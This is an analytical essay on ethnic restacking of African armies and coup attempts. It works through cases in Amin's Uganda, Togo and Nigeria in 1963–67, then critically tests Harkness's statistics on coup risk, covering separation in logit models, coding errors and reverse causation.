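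Government and army shared the same bias at the end of Amin's rule, as Lindemann says, but the case is weaker for the years before 1977, when Amin faced nearly all the attempts against him. West Nilers, smaller northern groups and non-Ugandans held 75 per cent of the inner core in 1977 and 78 per cent in 1979, but they averaged only about half over the whole period, so their share must have been under half in some earlier years. The Baganda averaged a larger share of the inner core under Amin than under Obote.

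### Eight failed attempts

Harkness writes that Amin faced at least seven coup attempts. Lindemann lists eight: one in July 1971, two each in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and one in June 1977. He also lists one against Yoweri Museveni in 1988, which makes nine since independence, though his text gives the total as eight. Harkness's "at least seven" is consistent with Lindemann's eight under Amin, but the two disagree about what the attempts mean.

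It is uncertain whether soldiers attempted a coup in July 1971. The army was massacring Acholi and Langi soldiers in several barracks that month, and the regime hid the killings. The government may have described a massacre as the defeat of a coup.

The next attempt came nearly three years later, in March 1974, when Brigadier Charles Arube led troops from the Malire regiment, which had started the 1971 coup. Arube had secured Jinja for Amin during that coup, but now wanted to remove him and many of the foreign-born soldiers who had gained influence under him. His troops captured much of Kampala before the military police and other loyal units defeated them. Lindemann thinks most of the attempts came from discontented Lugbara officers whom Amin was gradually purging. Others came from Baganda and Basoga in the air force, who saw the favour shown to Kakwa and Nubians as a threat to their own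 positions.

This strongly supports Harkness's argument. Amin first turned on the Acholi and Langi, then on other groups from outside West Nile, and later on non-Muslims among his own supporters. At each stage, men who had been safe could see that they might be next. Zirker believes the regime became less stable as Amin's base of support narrowed. But little is known about most of the plots, and in Arube's case personal ambition is hard to rule out.

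Lindemann replies that none of the eight coup attempts succeeded, because Kakwa and Nubians held the important units and stayed loyal. He considers the regime biased towards this core group rather than polarised between it and the Lugbara. But an observer in early 1974, when rebels were able to take much of the capital, might easily have called the army polarised, and Amin's survival should not decide which description is right.

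Obote and Amin each governed independent Uganda for a little over eight years, which makes their records easy to compare:

| | Obote, 1962–71 | Amin, 1971–79 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed coup attempts on Lindemann's list | 0 | 8 |
| Successful coups against the ruler | 1 | 0 |
| All attempts | 1 | 8 |

Amin's restacking was a disaster if judged by coup attempts, which came about once a year, but his army protected him from successful coups better than Obote's had. Attempts are the right measure for Harkness's claim that restacking provokes officers, because a failed plotter has still chosen to rebel. Successful coups matter more for judging whether restacking helps a ruler stay in office.

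Amin's survival was probably due to more than luck. Lindemann cites a count of 90 successful coups and 91 failed attempts in sub-Saharan Africa between 1956 and 2010, so about half of all attempts succeeded. If each of the eight attempts against Amin had an even chance of success, he would have survived them all only about once in 256 times. If each had a one in four chance, he would have survived them all about 10 per cent of the time. This assumes the attempts were independent and equally serious, which they were not, but it suggests that he had made his government harder to overthrow.

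How much of this was due to ethnicity is uncertain. Amin also relied on the military police, a presidential bodyguard and new security agencies, all dominated by Kakwa, Nubians and foreigners. Obote's General Service Unit had failed to save him, so having a second force was not enough. Amin's forces were stronger, and he had already killed or driven out most of the soldiers who might have organised against him. Even so, he was taking a large risk. A ruler who faced eight coup attempts, each with a one in ten chance of success, would fall more often than not.

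After Amin seized a strip of Tanzanian territory, Tanzania's army drove him out in 1979 with the help of Ugandan exiles, including a force of mainly Acholi and Langi soldiers loyal to Obote. Amin's successor, Yusuf Lule, a Muganda, planned to recruit a new army from all of Uganda's ethnic groups. This would have brought in many Baganda and weakened the two factions that had done most of the exiles' fighting, Obote's supporters and a western force under Museveni. Lindemann considers the plan the main reason Lule soon lost office.

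## Togo and Nigeria: the coups of 1963 to 1967

The men who led the overthrow of Togo's president, Sylvanus Olympio, on 13 January 1963 had recently been discharged from the French army, and Olympio had refused to take them into his own. Amin's followers in Uganda were already in the army and believed they were about to lose their positions. Men who are refused entry have a grievance but no unit, so they need help from soldiers who are already inside.

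### Togo's unwanted veterans

Togo had fewer than two million people and an infantry force of about 250 men. Olympio turned away 626 returning veterans by First's count, or 1,000 according to a magazine correspondent at the time. Accepting even 626 would have made the army three and a half times as large.

Olympio's main reason was money. *West Africa's first coup* (Skinner, 2019) reports that he insisted on armed forces the country could afford, and Togo depended heavily on a handful of exports. An LSE blog post adds that he had originally meant to disband the army because he considered it a luxury. Time magazine blamed the coup on his "zealous economies".

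He may also have despised the veterans. GhanaWeb (2023) reports, without giving a source, that he told their leader he would sooner hire unemployed school-leavers than "you mercenaries who were killing our Algerian brothers". The men counted as volunteers because France governed Togo under United Nations supervision and could not conscript soldiers there. Skinner notes, however, that some may have enlisted under pressure. They came home to find no work, faced stigma for having fought other Africans' independence movements, and waited a long time for their French pensions.

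The veterans were Kabyè (also spelled Kabre), a northern people, whereas Olympio's party was strongest in the south, where most of the Ewe lived. His refusal therefore kept northerners out of the army, but it is doubtful that he meant it to. He hardly wanted an army at all, and if he had wanted a southern one, he would have recruited southerners. The remark about school-leavers, if he made it, is slight evidence that he did mean to exclude northerners, because the south had more schools. But there is no sign that he was dismissing northern officers or promoting southerners over them. Emmanuel Bodjollé, who led the veterans, and Etienne Eyadéma, who became the best known of them, had both been sergeants.

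The plotters had allies in the security forces. Olympio's tight military budget had also hurt serving soldiers, which gave them a reason to help, and GhanaWeb reports that gendarmerie officers joined the planning. Early on 13 January, soldiers shot Olympio outside the American embassy in Lomé, the capital. They said he had been trying to escape, but an American vice-consul watching from across the street had seen him standing under guard near the embassy gate, and a doctor found bayonet wounds as well as bullet wounds. Eyadéma told two journalists that he had fired the shots himself.

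Within three days the soldiers had made Nicolas Grunitzky, an old rival of Olympio's, provisional president. He announced that he would triple the army to make room for the veterans, and it later grew to 1,200 men. Bodjollé made himself a colonel and Eyadéma became a major. The scholar Kenneth Grundy, quoted in the LSE post, found no evidence that the soldiers had any definite plan for replacing the government they overthrew, which, like the promotions and the larger army, fits a dispute over jobs.

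Some people suspected that the soldiers had not acted alone. Mediapart, a French news site, reports that Olympio's interior minister, Théophile Mally, accused the French ambassador and some French officers of inciting them, which France denied. Olympio had been planning to take Togo out of the French-run currency zone. Others suspected Ghana's president, Nkrumah, who wanted to absorb Togo into his own country. Skinner points out that the story of soldiers with no politics suited the new Togolese government, France and Ghana, which all wanted to avoid awkward questions. That is a good reason to be careful with it. However, the historian Alexander Keese searched the French archives and found no proof that France was behind the coup, and Nkrumah had little reason to want Grunitzky in power, since France had long favoured him. Even if foreigners did encourage the coup, they would have needed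 soldiers who were already angry.

Hiring the veterans might not have saved Olympio. It would have avoided the commitment problem, because it required money but no promise about the distant future. But about seven in ten of his soldiers would then have been northern veterans serving a southern president, a mismatch that is also dangerous by Lindemann's reasoning.

### Eyadéma takes power and then builds his army

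After 1963, as First describes it, Grunitzky governed on behalf of a mostly northern army, while southern civil servants, mainly Ewe, staffed the ministries and resented the arrangement. Eyadéma pushed Bodjollé out after two years and took command. In November 1966 some of the government's most senior administrators tried to overthrow it. They printed leaflets on government presses and, led by Noel Kutuklui, a lawyer who headed what remained of Olympio's party, occupied the radio station. The army cleared their supporters off the streets. This counts as a coup attempt because senior officials took part, but none of them was an officer protecting a command.

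Eyadéma seized power on 13 January 1967, four years to the day after Olympio's death. Decalo's explanation, as summarised by Skinner, is that Eyadéma had claimed credit for the killing and expected a murder trial if Olympio's followers returned to government. The November attempt must have made that seem more likely. So fear may well have driven him, and he struck while he still commanded the army, much as Harkness would expect of a threatened officer. But he feared punishment for a killing he had boasted of, and he would have been in the same danger had he been Ewe. The French writer François-Xavier Verschave credits France with keeping a friend in power. That may help explain why Eyadéma lasted 38 years, but not why he acted that January.

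Most of the ethnic stacking in Togo's army followed the coups. Eyadéma recruited heavily among the Kabyè until they dominated the army, which installed his son when he died in 2005. The stacking met little resistance from officers, probably in part because of the army's expansion in 1963. Once the army had grown to 1,200 men, the original 250 made up only about a fifth of it. Even if all of them had been southerners, Eyadéma would have had few officers from rival groups to push out.

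### Nigeria's officers and the regional quota

Nigeria became independent in October 1960 with three regions, each with a dominant people: the Hausa-Fulani in the North, the Yoruba in the West and the Igbo in the East. The Northern People's Congress led the federal government and most soldiers were northerners, but most officers were southerners. Ejiogu reproduces figures from two historians of the Nigerian army, Robin Luckham and N. J. Miners. Before independence, easterners held 37 of 57 commissions and northerners eight. Schooling gave all southerners an advantage, but the Yoruba showed little interest in the army. As late as 1966, only 700 of its 10,500 soldiers were Yoruba.

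The officer corps was also growing fast. On 1 January 1960 it had 228 British officers and 50 Nigerians. Six years later the British had left and it had 517 Nigerian officers. Whoever controlled officer recruitment in those years would therefore shape the army for decades.

Northern politicians used their power to change the regional makeup of the officer corps. They reserved half of all officer cadet places for the North and a quarter each for the East and West, lowered the entry requirements and failed fewer applicants in the selection tests. Ahmadu Bello, the North's premier and the most powerful politician in the country, urged schoolboys to enlist and "show that they were not women". The policy worked, and northerners made up 104 of the 216 officers who entered under the quota, compared with 66 easterners and 46 westerners.

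Ejiogu regards this as stacking. It was at least a deliberate change in the ethnic pattern of the corps by politicians whose own region gained from it. But the North had about half of Nigeria's people, so the quota could also be defended as giving each region its fair share. And it removed nobody, since it applied only to new entrants. The ranks of combat officers on the eve of the first coup show how far the change had reached:

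| Rank | Igbo | Yoruba | Other southerners | Northerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel and above | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Lieutenant-colonel | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Major | 21 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Captain | 15 | 12 | 8 | 17 |
| Lieutenant | 20 | 10 | 6 | 22 |
| Second lieutenant | 42 | 32 | 23 | 70 |

The "other southerners" include some Igbo from west of the Niger.

Two thirds of the majors were Igbo, while the largest group at every rank below them was northern. An Igbo major did not have to fear for his present post, but he could see these northerners rising behind him, and a northern government choosing colonels in the 1970s would have had many of them to choose from. Of the 17 officers whose seniority dated from 1957–58, 11 were Igbo and two were northerners. Of the 164 whose seniority dated from 1963–64, 32 were Igbo and 74 were northerners.

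Promotion had slowed as well. *Military Coups and Military Regimes in Africa* (Japhet 1978) describes a few years of very rapid promotion, as Africans took over British posts, followed by almost none. The officers commissioned in 1958 and 1959 had risen fastest to the rank of major and then stayed at that rank, and most of the plotters of January 1966 came from among them. The quota and the lack of promotion gave southern majors a possible motive for a coup, but whether it was their actual motive has to be judged from what they did and said.

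### The majors' coup of January 1966

The plot began in August 1965, when three officers shared their disgust at Nigerian politics. By November, according to First, the inner circle had seven members, six Igbo and one Yoruba. On the night of 14 January 1966 they struck in Lagos, then the federal capital, in Ibadan in the West, and in Kaduna, the northern capital. They killed Prime Minister Abubakar Tafawa Balewa, his finance minister, the northern premier Ahmadu Bello, the western premier and seven senior officers.

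Major Chukwuma Nzeogwu took Kaduna without much trouble. The plot failed in Lagos because the army's commander, General Aguiyi-Ironsi, escaped the men who came for him and persuaded several units to side with him within hours. Two days later, what was left of the cabinet, leaderless and divided, handed power to Aguiyi-Ironsi, who was an Igbo. Nzeogwu surrendered soon afterwards.

Within months many Nigerians, above all in the North, believed that the coup was an Igbo plot to take over Nigeria. The later military government officially said the same. Miners's list of 26 officers who took part has 22 Igbo, four Yoruba and no northerners. The killings looked just as one-sided. The majors killed two of the country's four regional premiers and spared the two who were Igbo, Michael Okpara of the East and Dennis Osadebay of the Mid-West, a region split from the West in 1963. According to the table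 above, the army had five northern officers of the rank of lieutenant-colonel or higher. The plotters killed four of them, along with two of the six Yoruba at those ranks and one of the six Igbo, a quartermaster who would not give up the keys to the armoury.

First and Ejiogu both reject the charge. Ejiogu argues that the plotters were mostly Igbo because the majors were. He is right about the majors. Seven of the eight on the list were Igbo, and a random draw of eight majors from the corps would have included at least seven Igbo about one time in four, counting the two Igbo classed among the "other southerners". But his argument fails for the junior officers. Of the 18 captains and lieutenants involved, 15 were Igbo, although Igbo officers made up well under half of those ranks even if all the "other southerners" are counted as Igbo.

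Friendship can explain some of this. According to First, the planners were a closed group of men who had been at school and on army courses together. Seven of the participants had overlapped at Sandhurst. Plotters recruit people they trust, and in Nigeria trust often followed ethnic lines. Ejiogu also thinks that northern officers, who owed their entry to the ruling party, were less likely to turn against it.

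The majors presented their coup as an attack on corruption and tribalism, not as a defence of Igbo interests. In a broadcast from Kaduna, Nzeogwu named his enemies as men who took ten per cent on contracts and "the tribalists, the nepotists". The majors planned to release Obafemi Awolowo, the imprisoned Yoruba leader, and make him head of an interim government, which makes it unlikely that they sought Igbo rule. Nzeogwu had grown up in the North, spoke fluent Hausa and had mostly northern friends. The following year he opposed the secession of the Igbo-dominated East.

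The behaviour of other Igbo officers is perhaps the strongest evidence against a general conspiracy. Weeks before the coup, Ironsi heard talk of one in the officers' mess and reported it to the government. Lieutenant-Colonel Ojukwu, who commanded the garrison at Kano, refused to send Nzeogwu the cash to pay his troops. Believers in the plot answered each of these facts with claims that could be used to dismiss any evidence, for example that Ironsi's assigned role was to appear surprised.

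The survival of the Igbo premiers is harder to explain away, though the plotters had planned to deal with them. Nzeogwu said the group had agreed to seize and shoot three regional premiers. Major Ifeajuna, who led the Lagos operation, was to go on to the East and arrest its politicians. A northern officer there received a signal to arrest the ministers, but he could not confirm it and only surrounded their houses. Ifeajuna arrived too late. Nzeogwu was furious that Okpara was alive and complained that some of his colleagues had lost heart. Okpara may have survived because of muddle, because the plotters were reluctant to kill a fellow Igbo, or both.

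On balance, the coup was a revolt against the politicians, though the plotters' ethnic make-up affected whom they trusted and perhaps whom they spared. Many people saw it as a revolt against the politicians at first. Crowds celebrated, and people in the North looted the houses of their own ministers. The evidence for a third motive, fear of the northern quota, is weak. When Nzeogwu surrendered, he set five conditions: safe conduct, immunity from prosecution, a bar on the old politicians' return, compensation for the families of the dead, and the release of his men. None concerned promotions or the balance of the officer corps. He might have hidden a selfish motive, but it is hard to see why men worried about the quota would have acted in January 1966, when northerners were still years away from dominating the rank of major.

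First has a better explanation for the date. The plotters brought the coup forward because they expected the government to send the army into the West, where opposition to the premier had become violent. According to Ejiogu, officers in the group already resented the government's use of soldiers to suppress unrest in the Middle Belt, the ethnically mixed southern part of the North.

Lindemann's matrix fits this case rather better than Harkness's theory does. After Balewa disappeared, the cabinet split into two rival party camps, each with its own candidate for prime minister, and no group dominated the officers. Lindemann classes a polarised government with a polarised army as high-risk. But the plotters despised both camps, which is not how he expects such coups to come about.

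### Ironsi's six months

Ironsi did not set out to remove northern officers. He named Hassan Katsina, a northerner, military governor of the North, and made Yakubu Gowon, the only high-ranking northern officer to survive the January coup, the army's chief of staff. But he had to replace the officers killed in the coup, and most of the majors he promoted to lieutenant-colonel were Igbo. Igbo officers had held 21 of the 32 majors' posts before the coup, so promoting strictly by seniority would have produced much the same list, but a northern captain could easily have seen the promotions as the second stage of a takeover.

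In May 1966 Ironsi issued a decree that abolished the regions and merged their civil services. The decree mainly threatened northern civilians, who expected better-schooled southerners to take their jobs. Japhet writes that people saw Ironsi's steps towards a single Nigeria as attempts to deprive the North of power. Within days of the decree, an uprising began in the North, and mobs attacked Igbo residents. Ironsi had also kept the January plotters in prison without deciding what to do with them, and First lists their fate among the issues that broke his government.

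### The northern officers' counter-coup of July 1966

Northern officers mutinied on the night of 28 July. Over the next days they killed Ironsi, about forty officers and 194 other soldiers. Luckham's figures, which Ejiogu reproduces, list no northerners among the dead. Twenty-seven of the officers killed were Igbo, equal to about a quarter of the Igbo combat officers in the army at the start of the year. Gowon became head of state.

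These men may have been reacting to lost posts, acting for fear of losing them, or taking revenge. The North had lost most of its senior officers, but the January plotters had killed them, and there is little evidence that Ironsi was dismissing the rest. His promotions gave northerners more reason to fear losing posts than to complain of having lost them. That fear is plausible because many of the participants were young men who had entered through the northern recruitment drive, and they had lost their patrons when Bello, Balewa and the brigadiers were killed. In that respect they resembled Amin's followers. If Ironsi, or a successor chosen by Igbo colonels, had gone back to selecting cadets by their schooling, northerners would have lost their growing share of the officer corps.

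Ejiogu thinks the northern soldiers originally aimed to avenge the January dead and take the North out of Nigeria. Their choice of victims supports the motive of revenge, since they hunted down some of the January plotters in prison and, according to First, buried one of them alive. First also records a story that circulated among northerners, in which Brigadier Maimalari, the most senior northern officer, escaped in January and returned a fortnight later after telephoning Ironsi, and soldiers then shot him in cold blood. Maimalari had in fact died on the first night, but his men believed the story, and it made them want revenge.

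Revenge on the plotters cannot explain the killing of nearly two hundred ordinary soldiers, who had not planned the January coup and were not blocking any officer's promotion. The killers seem to have held all Igbo responsible for it, or to have wanted an army without them. The officers' wish to secede is also ambiguous. It suggests they were not fighting for posts in the federal army, but an independent North would have given them their own army, with no Igbo majors above them.

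Most likely, the rebels acted mainly out of anger over the January coup, and fear of what Ironsi would do next made waiting seem dangerous. They also had an unusually good chance of success, because an Igbo officer could not count on his mostly northern soldiers to protect him. The rebels were united by their region. They came from all over the North, and slightly more than half belonged to groups other than the Hausa-Fulani.

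The July 1966 coup fits the pattern of the coup trap better than anything else in these two countries, because the January coup created both the grievance and the fear that motivated it. The July coup also changed the army far more abruptly than the quota had. Surviving Igbo soldiers gathered in the East under Ojukwu, which split the army in two before the East seceded as Biafra in May 1967 and the civil war began.

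### Sorting the episodes

The five attempts fall into different categories when sorted by what had happened to the people who carried them out:

| Episode | Who acted | Replacement or refused entry | Best-supported motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Togo, January 1963 | Kabyè veterans, with help from inside | Refused entry | Jobs and pay |
| Togo, November 1966 | Senior civil servants and politicians | None | Return of Olympio's party to power |
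| Togo, January 1967 | Eyadéma | None | Fear of a murder trial |
| Nigeria, January 1966 | Mostly Igbo majors | None shown; slow displacement by the quota possible | Anger at politicians |
| Nigeria, July 1966 | Northern officers | Expected replacement, after the killing of senior northerners | Revenge, mixed with fear |

No one in the table was an officer whom the sitting ruler had begun to replace. The July 1966 coup comes closest, but that ruler had inherited a purge carried out by his enemies. The January 1966 coup could be classified differently depending on how a researcher treats the quota. If the quota counts as restacking, Nigeria would be recorded as a country where a government rebuilt its officer corps and then lost power in a coup. That would be accurate, even though none of the plotters is known to have complained about the quota.

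## Whether the cross-national figures show cause and effect

For each of 43 countries, Harkness had to make judgements like the one about Nigeria's quota, because she had to categorise borderline cases before she could count them. In her 2016 article, she concludes that ethnic manipulation inside armies has "driven coup attempts". This is right only if the pattern in her figures does not come from chance, miscoding, or rulers who rebuilt their armies along ethnic lines because they already expected a coup.

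In one test she compared countries over their first twenty years of independence, and in the other she examined what happened after power changed hands constitutionally.

### Coup attempts in the first twenty years

For the first test, Harkness recorded three things about each country: how many coup attempts it had, whether its rulers tried to build an ethnic army or followed a more inclusive policy, and whether the officer corps at independence was matched or unmatched. Her coup counts come from a list based on the work of the political scientist Patrick McGowan. No such list existed for the other two, so she compiled her own from archives in Africa, Europe and the United States and from books and reference works (Harkness 2018, *Statistical Tests*, in *When Soldiers Rebel*).

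| Rulers' policy | Officers at independence | Countries | Average coup attempts | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Matched | 6 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Ethnic | Matched | 11 | 0.91 | 10 |
| Inclusive | Unmatched | 14 | 1.07 | 15 |
| Ethnic | Unmatched | 12 | 3.91 | 47 |

The twelve countries whose rulers tried to restack an unmatched corps averaged 3.91 coup attempts each, or about one every five years. The other 31 countries averaged 0.90. The first average is 4.3 times the second, which is roughly the "four times" that people usually quote. Multiplying each average by the number of countries gives 47 attempts in the first group and 28 in the second, for a total of 75.

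That number depends on which countries the twelve are compared with. Harkness's regression adjusts for other differences between countries, and its coefficients imply that the twelve had about 6.5 times as many coup attempts as the first group in the table, 4.3 times as many as the second and 3.2 times as many as the third. The 6.5 is the least useful of these, because the first group differs from the twelve in both its policy and the officers it inherited. The 4.3 compares the twelve with rulers who also favoured co-ethnics but had no other officers to replace. The 3.2 is the relevant figure for a ruler deciding whether to replace inherited officers from other ethnic groups, because the third group inherited such officers too and kept them.

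Harkness's argument also implies that an ethnic policy and an unmatched officer corps should together produce more coup attempts than their separate effects predict. In her regression, an ethnic policy with matched officers is associated with about 1.5 times as many attempts as in the first group (6.5 divided by 4.3), and an unmatched corps under an inclusive policy with about twice as many. If the two effects multiplied, the twelve countries with both would have about three times as many attempts as the first group. They had 6.5 times as many, about double that prediction.

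Harkness and Lindemann disagree about rulers who keep officers from other ethnic groups, as those in the third group of countries did. These fourteen countries averaged 1.07 coup attempts in twenty years, only slightly more than the 0.91 in countries where an ethnic policy met no resistance from existing officers. If keeping such officers were dangerous in itself, the average should be higher. But the officers can come from a mixture of groups in which none dominates, and Lindemann would call that balanced and expect little trouble. Testing his view would require separate figures for the countries where a single rival group commanded the army, and the averages combine them with the rest.

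### How precise the multiples are

The estimates are imprecise because they rest on so few countries. The risk is estimated to be 6.5 times as high, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.9 to 23 times.

In the comparison with the third group, the averages differ by a factor of 3.7, and the raw counts allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. If every attempt were an independent event, the true ratio would probably lie between 2.0 and 6.5. However, coup attempts cluster. Amin faced eight in six years on Lindemann's list. If this clustering makes the counts vary three times as much as independent events would, the range widens to between 1.3 and 10. Restacking still goes with more coups, but 26 countries are too few to show whether the danger doubles or quadruples.

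A single very unstable country could not have produced the result. If one of the twelve had nine attempts, as Uganda did by 1977, the other eleven would still average about 3.5.

The runs create another problem because a count of attempts gives most weight to countries already in a coup trap. When a country's first coup leads to three more, it is fair to attribute all four to restacking if restacking provoked the first, but wrong if the first had some other cause, as Togo's did. A count of countries with at least one attempt would be less sensitive to this, but it would lose information about how many attempts each country had.

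Poverty is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The Globalist reports that each doubling of income cuts the risk by 40 to 70 per cent. If that is right, income alone could produce a ratio of 4.3 only if the other 31 countries were between about two and seven times as rich as the twelve. Some new African states did differ that much in income, but it would be surprising if those differences happened to divide the countries in just this way.

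### Constitutional transfers of power

The second test covers 69 constitutional transfers of power, through either an election or a succession after a death or resignation. Harkness asked whether the new leader came from a different ethnic group and whether an earlier ruler had stacked the army. Where both were true, coup attempts followed 15 of 20 transfers. In the other three combinations, attempts followed 5 of 22 transfers, 2 of 12 and none of 15.

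Chance is not a plausible explanation for this. If the 22 attempts had fallen at random among the 69 transfers, the probability of fifteen or more landing in that group of 20 would be less than one in a hundred thousand. That calculation overstates the evidence by treating every transfer as independent, when the same countries appear repeatedly, but chance would remain implausible even after a substantial correction. The change of ethnic group cannot be the whole explanation either, because no comparison group had a rate above 23 per cent, including the one in which the leader's ethnic group changed but nobody had stacked the army.

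People who cite this work usually give a different number, such as the almost 90 per cent for elections in ADF's *Ethnic stacking fuels coups* (2020). Harkness calculated the precise figure, 89 per cent, by entering an election, a stacked army and a change of ethnic group into a statistical model of the probability of a coup attempt. The observed rate, for constitutional transfers of every kind, was 15 in 20, or 75 per cent. With only 20 cases, a true risk between about 53 and 89 per cent could easily have produced that rate.

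The group with no coup attempts also causes a problem for the model. Harkness used a logit model, the standard tool for outcomes that either happen or don't, in which a coefficient measures a difference in log odds. Fifteen attempts in 20 transfers give odds of three to one, and the logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. No attempts in 15 transfers give odds of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. The software can therefore always improve the fit by making the coefficient larger, and it stops only when the improvement becomes too small to register.

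Statisticians call this separation. According to *Detecting and Correcting for Separation in Strategic Choice Models*, it tends to inflate both the estimates and their standard errors towards infinity. This explains why some coefficients in Harkness's second test are between 20 and 40. Taken literally, a coefficient of 20 would mean that a change of leader multiplied the odds of a coup by nearly 500 million.

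*A Solution to Separation in Binary Response Models* (Zorn 2017) uses a penalised method that keeps such estimates finite. In a comparison with no other variables, the correction amounts to adding half a coup attempt and half a transfer without one to each group. The log odds become 1.04 for the 20 dangerous transfers and −3.43 for the 15 quiet ones. The difference of about 4.5 means the odds of a coup attempt are nearly 90 times as high in the dangerous group. The range around that figure is very wide, from about 4 to well over 1,000, but even the lower end is a substantial effect.

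Separation alone does not make the 89 per cent estimate wrong, because the very large coefficients mostly cancel out when the model calculates a probability for a group that did have coups. A better reason for caution is that the estimate covers only elections and so rests on fewer than 69 transfers. It also depends on the values Harkness chose for the other variables. The fifteen transfers without a coup attempt do not prove safety either, since a run that long would still occur about one time in twenty if the true risk were 18 per cent per transfer.

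Officers' motives are less clear from the test. It records that a new leader faced an army stacked for somebody else, but not whether he then dismissed anyone, so either fear of removal or simple mismatch could explain the 15 in 20. The interval between transfer and coup also matters. Harkness writes that Kenya's only coup attempt came "during the transition from Kenyatta to Moi", but Moi took office in 1978 and the attempt was in 1982. Four years is long enough for a purge to frighten people or for unrelated grievances to develop.

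### The 2018 book and later checks

The book *When Soldiers Rebel* repeats the first result almost unchanged but lowers the second. According to the publisher's summary of the statistics chapter, Harkness still finds nearly four times as many coup attempts where rulers built ethnic armies out of a diverse officer corps. But when an election brought in a leader from outside the ethnic army, the risk of a coup attempt rises from under 25 per cent to 66 per cent. ADF printed the older figure of almost 90 per cent in 2020, two years after the book had lowered it.

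Mocheregwa (2021), in *Mocheregwa on Harkness, 'When Soldiers Rebel'*, gives a range of 66.7 to 72.2 per cent for the same risk. Harkness's book has one table for elections and another for all constitutional transfers, so the range probably combines the two. Thirteen attempts in 18 transfers would give 72.2 per cent, which suggests that Harkness reclassified a couple of cases when she extended the data to 2012. The shift from 75 to 72 per cent is unimportant, but the book's estimate for elections is more than twenty points below the article's.

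Mocheregwa also writes that countries with ethnically stacked armies had three times as many coup attempts as others. This is probably a different comparison from "nearly four times" rather than a revision of it, because it leaves out the condition that the officers were unmatched. In the 2016 figures, all 23 countries with an ethnic policy had 57 attempts, or 2.5 each, and the 20 with an inclusive policy had 18, or 0.9 each, a ratio of about 2.8. The Africa Center, a research institute on African security, leaves out the same condition but says that coup attempts were four times as likely where early leaders formed armies based on ethnicity. On Harkness's data this is too high, and it obscures her point that stacking was much less dangerous where there was nobody to displace.

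No independent replication of either test seems to have appeared by late 2026, although Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues repeated a related study of how dictators purge cabinet ministers after failed coups. Harkness's first test would not be difficult to recheck, at least for the coups, because Powell and Thyne (2011) published an alternative list covering 1950 to 2010.

There is also little published criticism of the numbers. One scholar, endorsing Dwyer's *Soldiers in Revolt*, praises it for avoiding the "casual primordialism" of ideas such as ethnic armies and coup traps. Primordialism is the belief that ethnic loyalties are ancient and fixed. Harkness's explanation doesn't depend on it, because she argues that officers were defending their careers. Dwyer's work on mutinies does suggest a possible problem with the coding, however. If soldiers often mutiny to get a hearing from their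 superiors rather than to remove them, a coup list that includes mutinies will exaggerate how often soldiers wanted power.

### Missing countries and coders' judgement

Ten African countries are missing from the first test. If all ten had rulers who restacked an unmatched corps and faced no coup attempts, the average for such rulers would fall from 3.9 attempts to 2.1, still about twice the average for rulers who left an unmatched corps alone. If all ten rulers had instead left an unmatched corps alone and faced four attempts each, the ratio between the two averages would drop to 1.7. Under both of these extreme assumptions, rulers who restacked still faced more attempts on average, but the ratio is much smaller.

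Miscoding fewer countries could weaken the result as much. Suppose that three of the twelve, with five attempts each, had in fact followed an inclusive policy. Moving them to the comparison group would raise that group's average to 1.8 and leave the other nine countries with an average of 3.6, so the ratio would fall from 3.7 to 2.0.

Errors of this kind are likely to favour the theory, because coups draw attention to armies. Journalists and historians write at length about ethnic appointments in an army that has just overthrown a government, but similar appointments in an army that has not staged a coup may go unrecorded. Many of the sources also date from after the coups, and a writer who knows that a coup followed can easily find signs of restacking in the events before it. For Amin's remaking of the Ugandan army, for example, Harkness cites a survey of the world's armies from 1983 and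 a database from 2009.

Harkness says the evidence was hard to obtain. The head archivist at Senegal's national archives told her the project was impossible because nobody had ever organised the military files. She also says the decisions she studied were often secret or controversial, so participants and observers had reasons to hide or distort what happened. At times she doubted she could collect enough reliable data.

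Her coding of the officer corps' make-up at independence is the most reliable, because European armies kept lists of their officers and the make-up was fixed before any African ruler could face a coup. Her coding of the rulers' policy is much more open to interpretation, since it depends on what they intended as well as whom they appointed.

Coding each country with one policy for the whole twenty years is also a problem. No single label fits Uganda between 1962 and 1982, when both Amin and Lule held power. Togo is a worse problem, because most of the stacking there came after the coup attempts of 1963, 1966 and 1967. If a coder gives Togo an ethnic policy because of Eyadéma's recruiting, those earlier attempts all count as evidence that stacking provokes coups.

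Togo's three attempts alone would hardly affect the result. For the twelve countries to average no more than the third group, about 34 of their 47 attempts would have to predate the restacking or be unrelated to it. That seems unlikely for the group as a whole, but twenty-year totals cannot rule it out.

Harkness's later dataset on ethnic stacking codes each leader rather than each country, and the University of St Andrews reports that only 32.1 per cent of African leaders stacked their security forces. In the first test, 23 of 43 countries, or 53 per cent, have an ethnic policy. The two figures are compatible because they cover different periods and stacking declined as countries democratised. But they suggest that many leaders who never stacked their forces governed countries labelled "ethnic".

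The same dataset shows that it can be hard to tell whom a ruler was favouring. The leader's broad ethnic group played a part in 89 per cent of cases of stacking, but many leaders also relied on people from their region (39.6 per cent) or from a smaller subgroup (15.1 per cent). A coder who looked only for members of the leader's ethnic group could miss a policy like Nigeria's, which favoured a region containing many ethnic groups.

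### Rulers who already feared a coup

Even with perfect coding, the figures would not show whether ethnic restacking came before the threat of a coup or after it. Obote narrowed the ethnic makeup of his officer corps after two attempts on his life. If rulers in general restacked their armies because they had heard of plots, countries with restacking would have more coups whether or not restacking made coups more likely.

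In a made-up example, rulers who start out under threat face four coup attempts in twenty years, whether or not they restack the army, and other rulers face one. If every restacker was under threat and nobody else was, restackers would have four times as many attempts, even though restacking caused none of them. If the threat affected three quarters of restackers and one quarter of the others, the averages would be 3.25 and 1.75, a ratio of only 1.9. An earlier threat can therefore easily explain a large part of the gap. To explain nearly all of it, the threat would have to be much stronger than in this example, or affect almost all restackers and almost no one else.

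One of Harkness's three replies is that Europeans, not African rulers, chose the officers. This explains only why an officer corps did not match the ruler's ethnicity, but the comparison with the third group depends entirely on the ruler's decision to rebuild the corps along ethnic lines.

In her second reply, Harkness tests the objection directly. If rulers built ethnic armies because ethnic conflict already threatened them, they should have done so more often in countries with ethnic violence before independence. She found a correlation of −0.14 between the two, which is close to zero, not statistically significant, and negative where the objection predicts a positive correlation. With about forty countries, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.4 to 0.2, so the test rules out a strong positive link but not a weak one.

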